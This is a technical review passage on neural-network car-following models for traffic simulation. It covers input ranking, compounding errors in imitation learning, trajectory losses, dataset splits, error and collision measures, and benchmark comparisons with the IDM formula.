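For a master's thesis in Munich, *Analysis and Development of Car-Following models using xFCD*, Adil (2020) trained an LSTM on 1,453 car-following trips recorded by sensor-equipped cars, mostly in city traffic. The network received seven inputs and predicted the acceleration at the next step, 0.04 s later. Adil ranked the inputs by shuffling the values of each in turn and measuring how much the prediction loss rose.

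| Shuffled input | Increase in one-step loss |
|---|---|
| Follower's past acceleration | 80% |
| Follower's speed | 27% |
| Gap | 20% |
| Relative speed | 10% |
| Time headway | 0.5% |
| Vehicle in the left lane | 0.01% |
| Vehicle in the right lane | 0% |

The ranking shows that this network's one-step predictions depend heavily on past acceleration. It doesn't show that human drivers base their decisions on past acceleration, or that including it as an input improves a simulation. Past acceleration would also rank first for a network that merely copied it as its prediction. To find out whether the input helps, a modeller would have to train a second network without it and compare the two in closed-loop simulation.

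The lower entries also need careful interpretation, because shuffling one input at a time understates the importance of information that several inputs share. Time headway is roughly the gap divided by the speed, so when Adil shuffled the gap, the network could still estimate it from the speed and time headway.

Adil also compared the LSTM with the IDM on ten test trips. The LSTM's acceleration error was less than a tenth of the IDM's on nine trips, but its gap error was larger than the IDM's on three. This is partly because Adil calibrated the IDM separately on each trip to match speed and gap. But copying could also produce very small acceleration errors if the network received recorded accelerations during the test, so such errors are weak evidence that a network can follow a car. A simple check is to compare the network's error with that of pure copying on the same data, since a low loss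 means little if the network is barely more accurate.

De Haan and colleagues propose a more systematic way to choose inputs. They train one network with random subsets of the inputs switched off, so that it can work with any subset. They then let the network drive with different subsets and keep the subset that performs best. Adil's seven inputs would give 128 subsets, few enough to try all of them in a car-following simulation. The method needs a score for good driving, such as the simulated gap error or the number of collisions.

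Robotics researchers still struggle with the problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and observe that the only general fix so far is to ask an expert for corrections while the network drives, which is laborious. Otherwise, each case has needed its own fix. They also mention a competing explanation, that the failures come from feedback. Once a network drives, its actions determine the states it encounters next, and those states no longer resemble the training data. The two explanations are compatible, since relying on the dashboard light would be harmless if the recorded driver kept operating the brake.

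### How small errors grow

This change in the states a network encounters is called covariate shift. If a recorded driver always keeps a gap of about 22 m at 20 m/s, the data contain no example of what to do at 15 m. A network that follows slightly too closely soon reaches gaps for which it has no examples, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same outcome for causally confused networks, which have a low loss on recorded data but perform poorly once in control.

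In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose the network chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each bad step costs at most 1. After its first mistake, the network may be lost for the rest of the run. In T steps it has T chances to make that first mistake, and each can cost at most T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most

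T² × ε

In a 15-second simulation with ten steps per second, T is 150. If ε is 0.001, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.15 if one mistake did not make others more likely. Under the bound, the extra cost can be as high as 22.5, or 90 if the simulation is twice as long. The bound describes the worst case, and a network that recovers from its mistakes does much better.

The bound suits discrete choices, such as moves in a board game. Acceleration is continuous, and a network almost never outputs exactly the recorded value, so by this definition it is wrong at almost every step. For car-following, it is more useful to ask whether small errors grow or die out.

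Take three networks that have learned from steady following at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m. Each outputs an acceleration 0.1 m/s² too high in that state, so all three have the same one-step error on the recordings. They differ only in states the recordings do not contain:

- One does not react to the gap or the speeds at all.
- Another corrects gap errors at 0.1 m/s² per metre, measured from a desired gap that grows by 1 m for each extra 1 m/s. It also brakes by 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of closing speed.
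- The last has the wrong sign and accelerates by an extra 0.1 m/s² for each metre the gap is too short.

| | No reaction | Corrects errors | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too far forward after 5 s | 1.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| After 10 s | 5 m | 0.8 m | 11 m |
| After 15 s | 11 m | 1.0 m | Has hit the leader |
| Hits the leader after | 21 s | Never | 12 s |

If the network does not react to the gap, the follower's displacement is ½ × 0.1 × t², which reaches 11 m in 15 seconds. If it reacts correctly, the follower settles 1 m too close, where the correction of 0.1 m/s² per metre cancels the bias. If its reaction has the wrong sign, the error eventually doubles about every 2.2 seconds. The recordings cannot be used to tell the three networks apart because the recorded gap never changes, which is the identifiability problem again.

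Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that exponential growth of this kind can occur even in systems where disturbances die out quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. For any method that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, as a typical cloned network is, there is such a system in which the method's error grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. Over 150 steps, that amounts to a factor of about 1,500.

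The result assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, so it does not mean that every car-following network will fail. In car-following, the update equations for speed and gap are known exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that with known dynamics, a learner could consider only policies that damp out disturbances, which keeps the error in use within a fixed multiple of the training error, as in the middle column of the table. A modeller can therefore check in simulation whether a trained network returns to a steady gap after a disturbance.

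They also prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the expert recovers well from disturbances and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. Data from steady motorway following has little of this spread, which is the theoretical case for collecting or generating corrective examples.

In their simulations, networks that predicted several actions at once and carried them all out before taking a new observation did better than ordinary clones. The researchers attribute this to the test system settling without control. A car does not return to its proper gap without control, and a follower that commits to eight steps of 0.1 s can't respond to a braking leader for up to 0.8 s. The technique may therefore help less in car-following than in their test.

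### Training on whole trajectories

One-step losses do not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones. Suppose one network's predicted acceleration is always 0.1 m/s² too high, and another's is alternately 0.1 m/s² too high and too low. Both have a squared error of 0.01 m²/s⁴. If neither network reacts to the gap, after 15 seconds the constant error puts the follower 11 m out of position, and the alternating error less than 10 cm.

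A trajectory loss captures the difference. The modeller starts the follower in a recorded state, uses the network to simulate its driving behind the recorded leader, and compares the simulated gap or speed with the recorded one at every step. In the example, the constant error produces a mean squared gap error of about 25 m² over 15 seconds, and the alternating error produces almost none. Because the update equations are known, training can calculate how changing a weight affects the next acceleration and every later gap. The loss also penalises copying, because a network that only copies never starts to brake when it is fed its own outputs.

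Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of loss in *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*. They trained their network on single steps with recorded inputs until the squared error fell below 0.05, then switched to simulated trajectories in which the network received its own earlier predictions. Starting with single steps makes sense because an untrained network's simulated trajectories would soon become unrealistic. They did not report a comparison with and without the second phase, so it is unclear how much that phase contributed.

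The quantities in a trajectory loss also need suitable weights. In one version of their loss, Zhou and colleagues add the squared errors in acceleration, speed and gap without weighting them. On their test data these errors were 0.375, 0.684 and 19.25 in units of metres and seconds, so the gap made up about 95% of the sum. A network can therefore achieve a low loss with unrealistic accelerations.

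Trajectory losses have two limits that better weights don't remove. First, the simulated follower reaches new states but always follows recorded leaders, so if no recorded leader brakes at 6 m/s², the network never trains on braking that hard. Second, long simulations accumulate error from the recorded driver's unexplained choices. If the driver lets the gap grow by 10 m for no visible reason, a network that drove sensibly is penalized for 10 m of error.

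### One prediction for many drivers

Squared error makes training simple, but it also makes a network average over drivers. If half of the drivers in some state brake at 2 m/s² and half do not brake, the prediction with the smallest squared error is −1 m/s², which matches neither group. The same problem affects gaps. If half of the drivers prefer a gap of 15 m at a certain speed and the other half prefer 35 m, then at 25 m the first group accelerates and the second brakes. The average may be zero, so the simulated follower stays at a gap that no recorded driver chose. A traffic simulation made up of such followers has none of the tailgaters who matter most in a safety test.

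Codevilla and colleagues trained with the absolute error instead of the squared error because earlier work had found that it correlated better with driving performance. Minimizing the absolute error trains the network to predict the median. If 60% of drivers do not brake and 40% brake at 2 m/s², the median is zero, so the prediction does not reflect the drivers who brake. Changing the loss changes the prediction, but the network still gives a single answer for drivers who behave differently. And if only three people braked hard in the recordings, any single answer for hard braking reflects just those three.

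Some of the variation remains even for one driver. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Context Is Not Enough* that the same gap, speed and closing speed can precede different accelerations because the datasets leave out much of what influences a driver, such as brake lights, weather, road geometry and attention. The remaining deviations are not independent from one moment to the next because, for example, a distracted driver stays distracted for a while.

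This persistence strongly affects the simulated motion. A deviation of 0.5 m/s² that lasts three seconds changes the speed by 1.5 m/s. Deviations of the same typical size that are independent at every 0.1 s step mostly cancel, and change the speed by only about 0.3 m/s. For the same reason, it is not enough to draw a new acceleration at each step from probabilities output by a network, as Wei and colleagues did with 15 clusters of accelerations. If the draws alternate randomly between braking at 2 m/s² and not braking, the car moves almost as if it braked at a steady 1 m/s², so the simulated motion is again an average of the two behaviours.

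Zhang and colleagues address this with a recurrent network that predicts three quantities at each step: the mean acceleration, the size of the random deviation and how long deviations persist. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of quantities that vary smoothly over time, then generates the deviations. On highD, this method gave smaller simulation errors and more reliable uncertainty estimates than deterministic models or a version with fixed persistence. It describes how drivers vary in recorded situations. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this variation from the uncertainty caused by missing situations, and learning a wide spread of behaviour does not replace data on emergency braking.

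### Telling the network which regime it is in

Drivers may also respond differently when speeding up than when slowing down, and a network that averages the two responses will match neither. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a GRU to classify the current situation into one of six driving regimes, such as steady following, decelerating or standing still. An LSTM then predicts the acceleration from the regime, the gap, the relative speed and the follower's speed.

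The data came from the same 15 minutes of Interstate 80 traffic that several earlier studies used. Training and validation used 856 vehicle pairs from three lanes, and testing used 185 pairs from another lane. Two simulations each had a line of eight followers, one in mild and the other in strong stop-and-go traffic. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Test | Quantity | With regimes | Plain LSTM | IDM |
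|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle pairs | Acceleration (m²/s⁴) | 0.375 | 0.835 | 0.903 |
| Vehicle pairs | Gap (m²) | 19.3 | 26.1 | 44.1 |
| Mild stop-and-go | Acceleration | 0.339 | 0.306 | 0.756 |
| Mild stop-and-go | Gap | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Strong stop-and-go | Acceleration | 0.411 | 0.340 | 0.986 |
| Strong stop-and-go | Gap | 15.7 | 19.1 | 33.6 |

The regimes reduced the gap error in all three tests. They also more than halved the acceleration error for vehicle pairs, but the plain LSTM predicted acceleration better in the lines of vehicles. All models did badly on one follower in the strong stop-and-go traffic who suddenly slowed down for reasons that the leader's movement did not explain. There the squared gap error was 35 m² with regimes, 70 m² for the plain LSTM and 100 m² for the IDM.

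The regime labels bring back part of the copying problem. Zhou and colleagues assign them mainly from the slope of the follower's own speed, with thresholds at ±0.5 m/s². The label "decelerating" therefore gives the LSTM a rough description of what the follower is already doing. They also label whole segments of at least three seconds, so the label at a given moment can reflect what the driver did shortly afterwards. In simulation, the GRU has to supply the label from its own earlier predictions, and if it misses the start of braking, the LSTM receives the wrong regime.

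Regime labels can help when there are too few samples, because the network no longer has to learn from a few examples that slowing down differs from cruising. They do not make up for situations missing from the data. The six regimes have no separate category for emergency braking, so a stop at 6 m/s² gets the same label as easing off at 1 m/s².

### Memory, network size and regularisation

With a longer history, the network must learn to use more input values from the same recordings. With seven inputs at 25 samples per second, Adil's network received 175 numbers for one second of history and 525 for three seconds, but the number of different situations in the data stayed the same. An average trip lasted 33 seconds, enough for 33 separate one-second histories but only 11 three-second ones. Overlapping histories provide more training examples, but two consecutive three-second histories share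 74 of their 75 time steps.

Adil tried memories of 0.04, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. Two seconds worked best and three seconds worst. Adil suggests that drivers may not rely on events from three seconds ago, or that the network may be unable to learn such long dependencies. Too little data for the longer histories would produce the same result. The experiment therefore supports two seconds as a setting for this network and dataset, but provides little evidence about human memory.

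More weights create a similar problem. Adil's LSTM had two layers with 256 and 128 units, or roughly 470,000 weights, and was trained on about 930 trips. The LSTM by Zhou and colleagues had about 12,000 weights. A network with hundreds of weights per trip can memorise individual drivers' quirks and measurement errors, and it has far more ways than a smaller one to fit the recorded states while behaving differently elsewhere.

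Larger networks sometimes perform better, however. Codevilla and colleagues note that most earlier driving networks were kept small to avoid overfitting, but in their tests larger ones reacted better to traffic lights and moving objects. Their networks had to interpret camera images, which is much harder than working from a gap and two speeds, and were trained by default on ten hours of simulated driving. Codevilla and colleagues also found that adding more data of the same kind can reduce performance in new surroundings, because the amount of ordinary driving in the data grows faster than the number of rare events.

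Besides early stopping, the usual protections against overfitting to noise are weight decay and dropout. Weight decay penalises large weights and so favours smoother functions. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. All three methods can stop a network from fitting the measurement errors in ten recorded emergency stops, but they add no information about how drivers behave in situations that weren't recorded. Where there are no data, a smoother function may just respond more weakly to a leader who brakes hard.

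Modellers can also try to reduce copying by applying dropout to the inputs that reveal past actions. De Haan and colleagues found that their own search for the right inputs performed significantly better than this approach.

Early stopping can select the wrong network because it normally relies on the one-step error on held-out recordings, which copying lowers. In one experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues, the validation error fell throughout training while the error in closed-loop use rose. It is safer to save the network at several points during training, simulate each version behind leaders from held-out recordings, and keep the one that follows best.

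Codevilla and colleagues found that performance also varied considerably with the starting weights and the order of the training examples, even with the same data. Wei and colleagues trained each of their models 15 times from different random starting weights. In the lanes used for training, the recurrent network's collision rate differed substantially between runs, although its best version hit the leader in at most 1% of the test trips. A collision rate from a single training run may therefore depend heavily on chance.

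## Testing a model in traffic it was not trained on

A test can reveal faults only in situations that the test data contain. If the training and test data come from the same recordings, and those include no emergency stops, a network that never learned to brake hard can still get an excellent score. The value of a score therefore depends on how the test traffic differs from the training traffic and on what the modeller measures.

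### From shuffled time steps to emergency stops

The weakest test splits the recordings by time step. Mo, Shi and Di, for example, shuffled their pairs of states and accelerations before dividing them into training and test sets. If 70% of the steps are randomly assigned to training, 91% of the test steps have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. At ten samples per second, that neighbour is a tenth of a second away, and a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² changes speed by only 0.2 m/s in that time. The test set is therefore almost a copy of the training set. A bad score would show that training had failed altogether, but a network could get a good score by memorising examples instead of learning a rule.

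Holding out whole trajectories removes this overlap and reveals memorisation. But the test events still come from the same road and day, and often from the same traffic jam. When a wave of braking passes back through ten cars, it produces ten events in which the leaders slow down in nearly the same way, a second or two apart. A random split puts some of these events in the training set and some in the test set. Splitting by time mostly avoids this, for example by training on the first ten minutes of a recording and testing on the last five.

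Researchers sometimes conclude that a model generalizes well after testing it only on data from the same sources as its training data. *A CNN-LSTM Car-Following Model Considering Generalization Ability* (2023) defines generalization as the ability to work in a completely new environment. The study pooled 400 car-following periods from drone videos of urban expressways and from road experiments with adaptive cruise control, and trained the network on a random 70% of them. On the test periods, the network's mean squared speed error was 76% lower than the IDM's, which the study presents as a sign that the network transfers well. But the training data included periods from both sources, so the test periods did not come from a new environment.

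A test on held-out drivers shows whether the network has learned the habits of particular people. In drone recordings, nearly every vehicle appears once, so holding out trajectories also holds out drivers. When a dataset follows the same people over many trips, the modeller has to split the data by driver, as *MetaFollower* (2024) does by training on 33 drivers and testing on 11 others.

A model's error can rise modestly or sharply when it is tested on drivers it was not trained on. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a separate model on each of 20 drivers in Shanghai and tested each model on the other 19. The table shows the average gap error as a share of the recorded gap.

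| Trained on | Tested on other aggressive drivers | Tested on other conservative drivers |
|---|---|---|
| An aggressive driver (mean time gap 1.7 s) | 20% | 24% |
| A conservative driver (mean time gap 2.3 s) | 27% | 23% |

The conservative models transferred worst to aggressive drivers. Part of this comes from the error measure, because a 3 m error is a larger share of a short gap than of a long one.

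Testing at held-out sites shows whether a network depends on the speed limit, ramps or usual traffic density of one road. A modeller could train on five of the six highD sites and test on the sixth. But a new site with the same traffic adds little. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers a system that drives the whole car, trained on urban streets, then tested on roads from separate regions of the map and also raised the speeds to as much as 90 km/h.

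Testing a model on another dataset changes the country, the drivers, the cameras and the smoothing all at once. This is closer to what happens when somebody downloads a finished model and uses it elsewhere, but a bad result is harder to explain. Refitting the model first changes what the test measures. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) refitted its formula to each of three external datasets, and the parameters differed between datasets. Such a test shows whether the form of an equation suits new traffic, but not how the model would perform there without refitting.

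None of these tests is likely to contain many emergencies, so the modeller has to construct them. In the simplest version, the follower settles behind a leader at constant speed, and the leader then brakes to a standstill. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, 22 m apart, and the leader brakes at 6 m/s², the leader stops after 33 m. The follower then has 55 m to stop, so to pass the test it must brake at 3.6 m/s² or more, even if it starts at once. A driver who also brakes at 6 m/s² can wait 1.1 seconds before starting. A network that never brakes harder than 3 m/s², perhaps because no driver in the recordings did, hits the stationary leader at about 8 m/s even if it brakes at once.

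The simulation should limit braking to what tyres can deliver, or a model could pass by stopping impossibly fast. Repeating the test over a grid of speeds, gaps and leader decelerations shows where the model starts to fail. The test shows directly whether a model avoids a crash in situations missing from its training data, but not whether it brakes as a person would, because there is no recorded driver to compare it with.

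### Four measures of error

The one-step error is the average difference between predicted and recorded acceleration when the network receives recorded states. It takes little computation and suits a network that only has to predict what a nearby car will do in the next moment.

For a network that has to drive, the basic measure is the gap error in closed-loop simulation, which compares simulated and recorded gaps in the same way as the trajectory loss described earlier. Over all N simulated time steps, it is

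gap error = √( (1 / N) × Σ (simulated gap − recorded gap)² )

Many papers leave out the square root. An error of 55 m² in one paper is the same as 7.4 m in another.

Researchers usually report collisions as the share of simulated events in which the gap falls below zero, as in *MetaFollower*. The recorded driver followed the same leader without crashing, so every collision is the model's error. Shares from different studies are hard to compare, because a 30-second simulation gives a model twice as long to crash as a 15-second one. Collisions per hour of simulated driving would be fairer. Near misses matter too, and are commonly measured by the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed).

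A simulated car can hit its leader and still have a small gap error, because collisions tend to happen at short gaps, where an error of a few metres is enough to cause one. Suppose a recorded driver stops 2 m behind a queue and the simulated car ends up overlapping the leader by half a metre. The squared error at that moment is 6.25 m². If another simulated car follows at 50 m where the recorded driver kept 40 m, the squared error is 100 m², although nobody is in danger.

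String stability concerns a whole line of vehicles. Wang and colleagues give the standard condition in terms of how the predicted acceleration changes with each input, starting from steady following. If A_v, A_s and A_Δv are the changes in acceleration per unit of speed, gap and closing speed, a small disturbance shrinks from car to car when

A_v² − 2 × A_s + 2 × A_v × A_Δv > 0

For a neural network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can supply these three numbers. For the linear follower described earlier, with gap correction k₁, closing-speed response k₂ and time headway T, the condition becomes

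k₁ × T² + 2 × k₂ × T > 2

The follower that corrected its errors well in the earlier comparison had k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and T = 1 s. These values make the left-hand side 1.1, so the follower fails the condition. If its leader's speed rises and falls every 35 seconds, the follower's speed swings about 6% more than the leader's. In a line of such followers, the swing has tripled by the 20th. A test with a single follower would miss this fault, and a traffic simulation full of these drivers would produce jams.

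Wang and colleagues also test string stability directly by simulating a line of 100 vehicles. The first vehicle slows at 0.5 m/s² for three seconds, then speeds up again at the same rate. To count as stable, the model must make the disturbance shrink at every car behind it. But they point out that real traffic is often string unstable. A model of human drivers should therefore amplify disturbances about as much as recorded drivers do, although requiring stability makes sense for an automated vehicle.

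### How a low one-step error can accompany crashes

A network can have a small average error on recorded states and still crash in closed-loop simulation. For example, a driver might be travelling at 20 m/s, 22 m behind a leader who brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². The driver reacts after one second, brakes at the same rate and stops 2 m behind the leader. A network that brakes just as hard but starts 0.2 seconds later is wrong by 3 m/s² for two 0.1-second time steps when tested on the recorded states. This adds only 0.04 m/s² to the mean absolute error of a 15-second event. In closed-loop simulation, the network's car travels 4 m further before braking and hits the leader at about 3.5 m/s. A network that was off by a harmless 0.1 m/s², alternately too high and too low, would have an error two and a half times as large on the recorded states.

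A test on recorded states also cannot reveal the effects of covariate shift, described above, because every state comes from a driver who avoided dangerous situations. It does not penalise a model for copying past accelerations either.

Wei and colleagues tested the same models in traffic like their training data and in traffic unlike it. They kept 1,254 trajectories, averaging 14 seconds, from drone recordings of a 175 m stretch of highway in China. They trained the models on 70% of the trajectories in two westbound lanes and tested them on the rest, then on 100 trajectories from two eastbound lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense. The models were the IDM, a plain cloned network, a recurrent cloned network and their own active inference model. The active inference model keeps a running estimate of the traffic situation and chooses actions that should lead to the situations drivers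 prefer.

| Test | Same lanes as in training | New lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next acceleration from recorded states | Active inference best, then recurrent network, plain network, IDM | No significant difference between active inference and the two networks; IDM worse |
| Position in closed-loop simulation | Plain network best, then active inference, IDM, recurrent network | Plain network best, then active inference |
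| Collisions | None for the IDM; some for the other three | None for any model |

The plain network followed the recorded positions best, but anyone choosing a model by its one-step error in the familiar lanes would have rejected it.

The new lanes were easier. No model crashed there, and the position errors of all three learned models fell. Wei and colleagues attribute the higher collision rates in the familiar lanes to denser and more complex traffic, so unfamiliar traffic is not always a stricter test. The test also had only 100 trajectories, and a model that crashes in 1% of cases would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing that many without a collision.

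The IDM's position error rose in the new lanes, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the formula's inability to adapt to a different speed and density. Their fitting method may also have contributed. They chose the parameters to predict the next acceleration in the dense westbound traffic, and Kesting and Treiber found in Stuttgart that a driver's desired speed is hard to estimate from recordings of dense traffic. A poorly estimated desired speed would increase the position error most in faster lanes.

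Their position measure also leaves out the worst quarter of the trajectories. They ranked the trajectories by average position error and took the mean of the middle half. This makes comparisons between training runs steadier, but a model can drive badly on a quarter of the trajectories without getting a worse score. Their collision rates do include every trajectory.

Wei and colleagues also examined one crash by the active inference model. The model began to brake correctly but stopped responding to the growing danger as the leader came nearer. They attribute this to the absence of crashes in the training data. They then replaced the part of the model that had learned how traffic moves with simple equations of motion. The new version avoided every collision in the same tests, but many more of its trajectories strayed far from the recorded ones.

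Frequent updating can widen the gap between recorded states and closed-loop driving. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared a network trained on recorded states with one trained in closed-loop simulation, using six-second runs at intersections new to both. At the first intersection, when the networks predicted all six seconds at once, the network trained on recorded states crashed in about 1.3% of runs and the other in about 1.4%. When they made a new prediction every half second, the rates rose to about 10% and 4.6%. The network trained on recorded states did worse the more often it had to act on states that its own outputs had produced. The study tested movement through intersections, not car-following, but the result may be relevant because car-following networks usually update ten times a second or more.

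### Results within one set of recordings

The FollowNet benchmark of Chen and colleagues holds out 15% of the events in each dataset and simulates each one for 15 seconds. The table converts the benchmark's squared gap errors to metres. It also corrects the collision rates, which the paper labels as percentages although they are per thousand. SPMD appears twice because it consists of two sets of recordings.

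| Recordings | Test events (about) | Gap error: IDM | Gap error: plain network | Gap error: LSTM | Collisions: plain network | Collisions: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 1,880 | 5.2 m | 4.9 m | 4.8 m | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| SPMD, first set | 2,500 | 19.2 m | 7.5 m | 8.4 m | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| SPMD, second set | 3,640 | 11.8 m | 4.9 m | 4.7 m | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Waymo | 220 | 6.3 m | 4.1 m | 3.7 m | 4.6% | 0.5% |
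| NGSIM I-80 | 290 | 7.4 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Lyft | 3,610 | 10.2 m | 5.1 m | 5.1 m | 0% | 0% |

The networks' advantage in accuracy ranges from about 30 cm on highD to more than 10 m on the first SPMD set. They also crashed most often on that set, so a large advantage in gap error doesn't show that a network is safe. Chen and colleagues trained the plain network on the error in the gap rather than in acceleration, and it still hit the leader in one event out of nine, so the training loss doesn't explain the crashes.

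The choice of test recordings could easily change how safe a network appears. The plain network crashed once in 290 events on Interstate 80, and neither network crashed on Lyft. Chen and colleagues link the lack of crashes on Lyft to its time gaps, which were the longest in any of the datasets. A long gap gives a bad model more time to recover, so the collision rate depends partly on the gaps drivers kept in the recorded traffic.

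Collision rates also vary between studies that use the same data. *GenFollower* (2024) compares a driver based on a language model with the usual baselines on Waymo recordings. It reports a gap error of 3.8 m for its plain network, close to the 4.1 m in FollowNet, but that network crashed in 30% of simulated events, compared with 4.6% in FollowNet. Two networks with nearly the same average error can evidently differ greatly in the rare moments that end in a crash.

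The IDM had no collisions in FollowNet, a clear advantage over the networks, but the test events amount to only about 50 hours of driving. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as one collision every 17 hours, which would be far worse than a human driver's. The IDM's braking term is better evidence of its safety, because it grows without limit as the gap closes.

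### Reading a comparison across datasets

Chen and colleagues recommend testing models on datasets other than the one they were trained on, although their own benchmark does not do this. Wang and colleagues did so in a 2025 study of networks that learn from a language model. They trained each baseline on Interstate 80, US 101 or highD and tested it on all three. Every model received the same inputs: speed, gap and closing speed.

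The aggregated error in their results adjusts for how hard each dataset is to model. Wang and colleagues first fitted an IDM separately to each dataset, and these local fits had gap errors of 4.8 m on Interstate 80, 7.0 m on US 101 and 4.7 m on highD. Any other model's aggregated error works out as the ratio of its error to the local fit's error, averaged over the three datasets and multiplied by 5.3 m. The IDM fitted to Interstate 80 had errors of 4.8, 8.0 and 6.5 m, so its ratios are 1.00, 1.14 and 1.37. Their mean is 1.17, which gives an aggregated error of 6.2 m. This model's error was therefore on average 17% higher than that of an IDM fitted to the dataset being tested.

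| Training recordings | IDM: aggregated error | IDM: relative to local fits | Plain network: aggregated error | Plain network: relative to local fits | Collisions: IDM | Collisions: plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM I-80 | 6.2 m | 1.17 | 7.7 m | 1.45 | 0 | 149 |
| NGSIM US-101 | 13.6 m | 2.56 | 8.1 m | 1.53 | 0 | 127 |
| highD | 11.9 m | 2.25 | 11.4 m | 2.14 | 0 | 249 |

The IDM stayed free of collisions whichever dataset it was fitted to, but its accuracy didn't always transfer. When fitted to US 101, it had the largest average error of all six models. That average includes US 101 itself, where the ratio to a local fit's error is 1 by definition, so its error on the other two datasets must have averaged about 3.3 times that of a local fit. The ratio was about 2.9 for the IDM fitted to highD and only about 1.3 for the one fitted to Interstate 80. It is not obvious why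 the Interstate 80 fit transferred so much better than the US 101 fit, since both are congested Californian motorways.

The single best model in the table is an IDM, but averaged over the three training sets, the networks had a smaller error than the IDMs, at 9.1 m against 10.6 m. The average is the more realistic comparison, because a modeller with only one dataset can't choose the best of three models after seeing the test results, and can't know in advance whether that dataset will transfer as well as Interstate 80 or as badly as US 101.

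The collision counts are harder to interpret than the errors because the paper does not give the number of simulated trajectories behind them. (It mentions 25 trajectories, but only for a separate test of the language model.) Other studies suggest the scale. The first 15 minutes of the Interstate 80 data contain 3,366 vehicle trajectories, according to *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models*, and Chen and colleagues extracted 1,930 events of at least 15 seconds from the same period. Wang and colleagues required at least 30 seconds and kept 20% of each dataset for testing. If the three test sets held 1,000 trajectories in total, 149 collisions would be a rate of 15%, but if they held 5,000, it would be 3%. The counts can be used to rank models tested on the same trajectories, but they can't be compared with the percentages from FollowNet.

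The 30-second minimum duration also narrows the test by excluding fast cars, leaving only those that average at most 50 km/h in highD and about 77 km/h on US 101. The comparison therefore covers a change of country and recording method, but hardly any fast driving.

The Californian and German recordings also differ in sampling rate. Wang and colleagues state that car-following models do not depend on the sampling rate, but they also give this difference as one reason why models trained on one dataset did worse on another. Both statements can be true, because a network that turns the current state into an acceleration can run with any small time step, but the accelerations it learned from came from positions measured at different intervals and with different errors. Resampling all three datasets to a common rate and smoothing them in the same way would reduce this difference and show how much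 of the drop in performance comes from the traffic itself.

The published table gives only the combined result for each network, so it does not show how many of the highD network's 249 collisions happened on highD. FollowNet suggests that some did, because its plain network crashed in 4% of highD events even though it was trained and tested on that dataset. A full grid, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset, would separate poor transfer from poor driving on the training dataset.

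Full driving systems also perform worse on unfamiliar routes. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned systems on matched pairs of familiar and altered simulated routes. The systems' success rate fell by 22.8% on average on the altered routes, compared with 1.8% for a rule-based driver that the researchers had extended to handle the new situations.

### Whether networks beat formulas

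Networks have generally performed well on traffic like their training data. In addition to the FollowNet results, Zhou and colleagues found that a plain LSTM had a mean squared speed error of 0.81 m²/s² in an Interstate 80 lane kept out of training, compared with 1.33 m²/s² for the IDM. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the plain network matched drivers' behavior more closely than the IDM even in lanes with faster traffic.

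Some of the network's advantage may come from how researchers fit the formula. An IDM with one set of parameters for thousands of drivers gives them all the same desired time headway. An IDM fitted to single accelerations may do badly on whole trajectories. A fair comparison fits the formula and the network to the same recordings, with the same error measure, and allows both or neither to adapt to the individual driver.

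The argument for using formulas applies mostly to the IDM and a few similar ones. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) fitted five formulas to each of 42 drivers. The IDM and the Gipps model, which chooses a speed that keeps a safe distance, caused no collisions. The other three all caused collisions, especially on events held out from fitting. One of these, the Gazis-Herman-Rothery model, sets the acceleration in proportion to the difference in speed, so it doesn't react when both cars travel at the same speed, even if the gap is only one metre. Chen and colleagues recorded no collisions when they tested this formula, so the choice of test can give misleading results for formulas as well as networks.

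Whether gap error or collision rate matters more depends on how the model will be used. The network with the smaller gap error is a reasonable choice for reconstructing how a known group of drivers moved through a known jam. But a model that hits the car ahead in 4% of 15-second events can't be used to simulate hundreds of cars around an automated vehicle for hours, because each simulated car would crash about once every six minutes.

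For emergencies, the evidence favours neither type of model. The IDM's lack of collisions does not show that it brakes as people do, since people sometimes crash, and Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which rule-based car-following models did not carry over to emergencies and crashes. In their comparisons, Chen, Wei, Wang and their colleagues all placed the simulated follower behind recorded leaders, who rarely brake hard. The modeller therefore has to test separately how a model responds to a leader braking at 6 m/s².

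## Adding missing situations and borrowing from other drivers

The modeller has to add data to fill the empty and sparse cells that a coverage audit finds, because changing the loss or the network leaves them unfilled. Each new training example needs a state and an action. A state, such as a gap of 10 m at 30 m/s, is easy to make up, but the action is harder because it should be what a person would do in that state, and perhaps nobody has recorded that.

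### Pooling recordings

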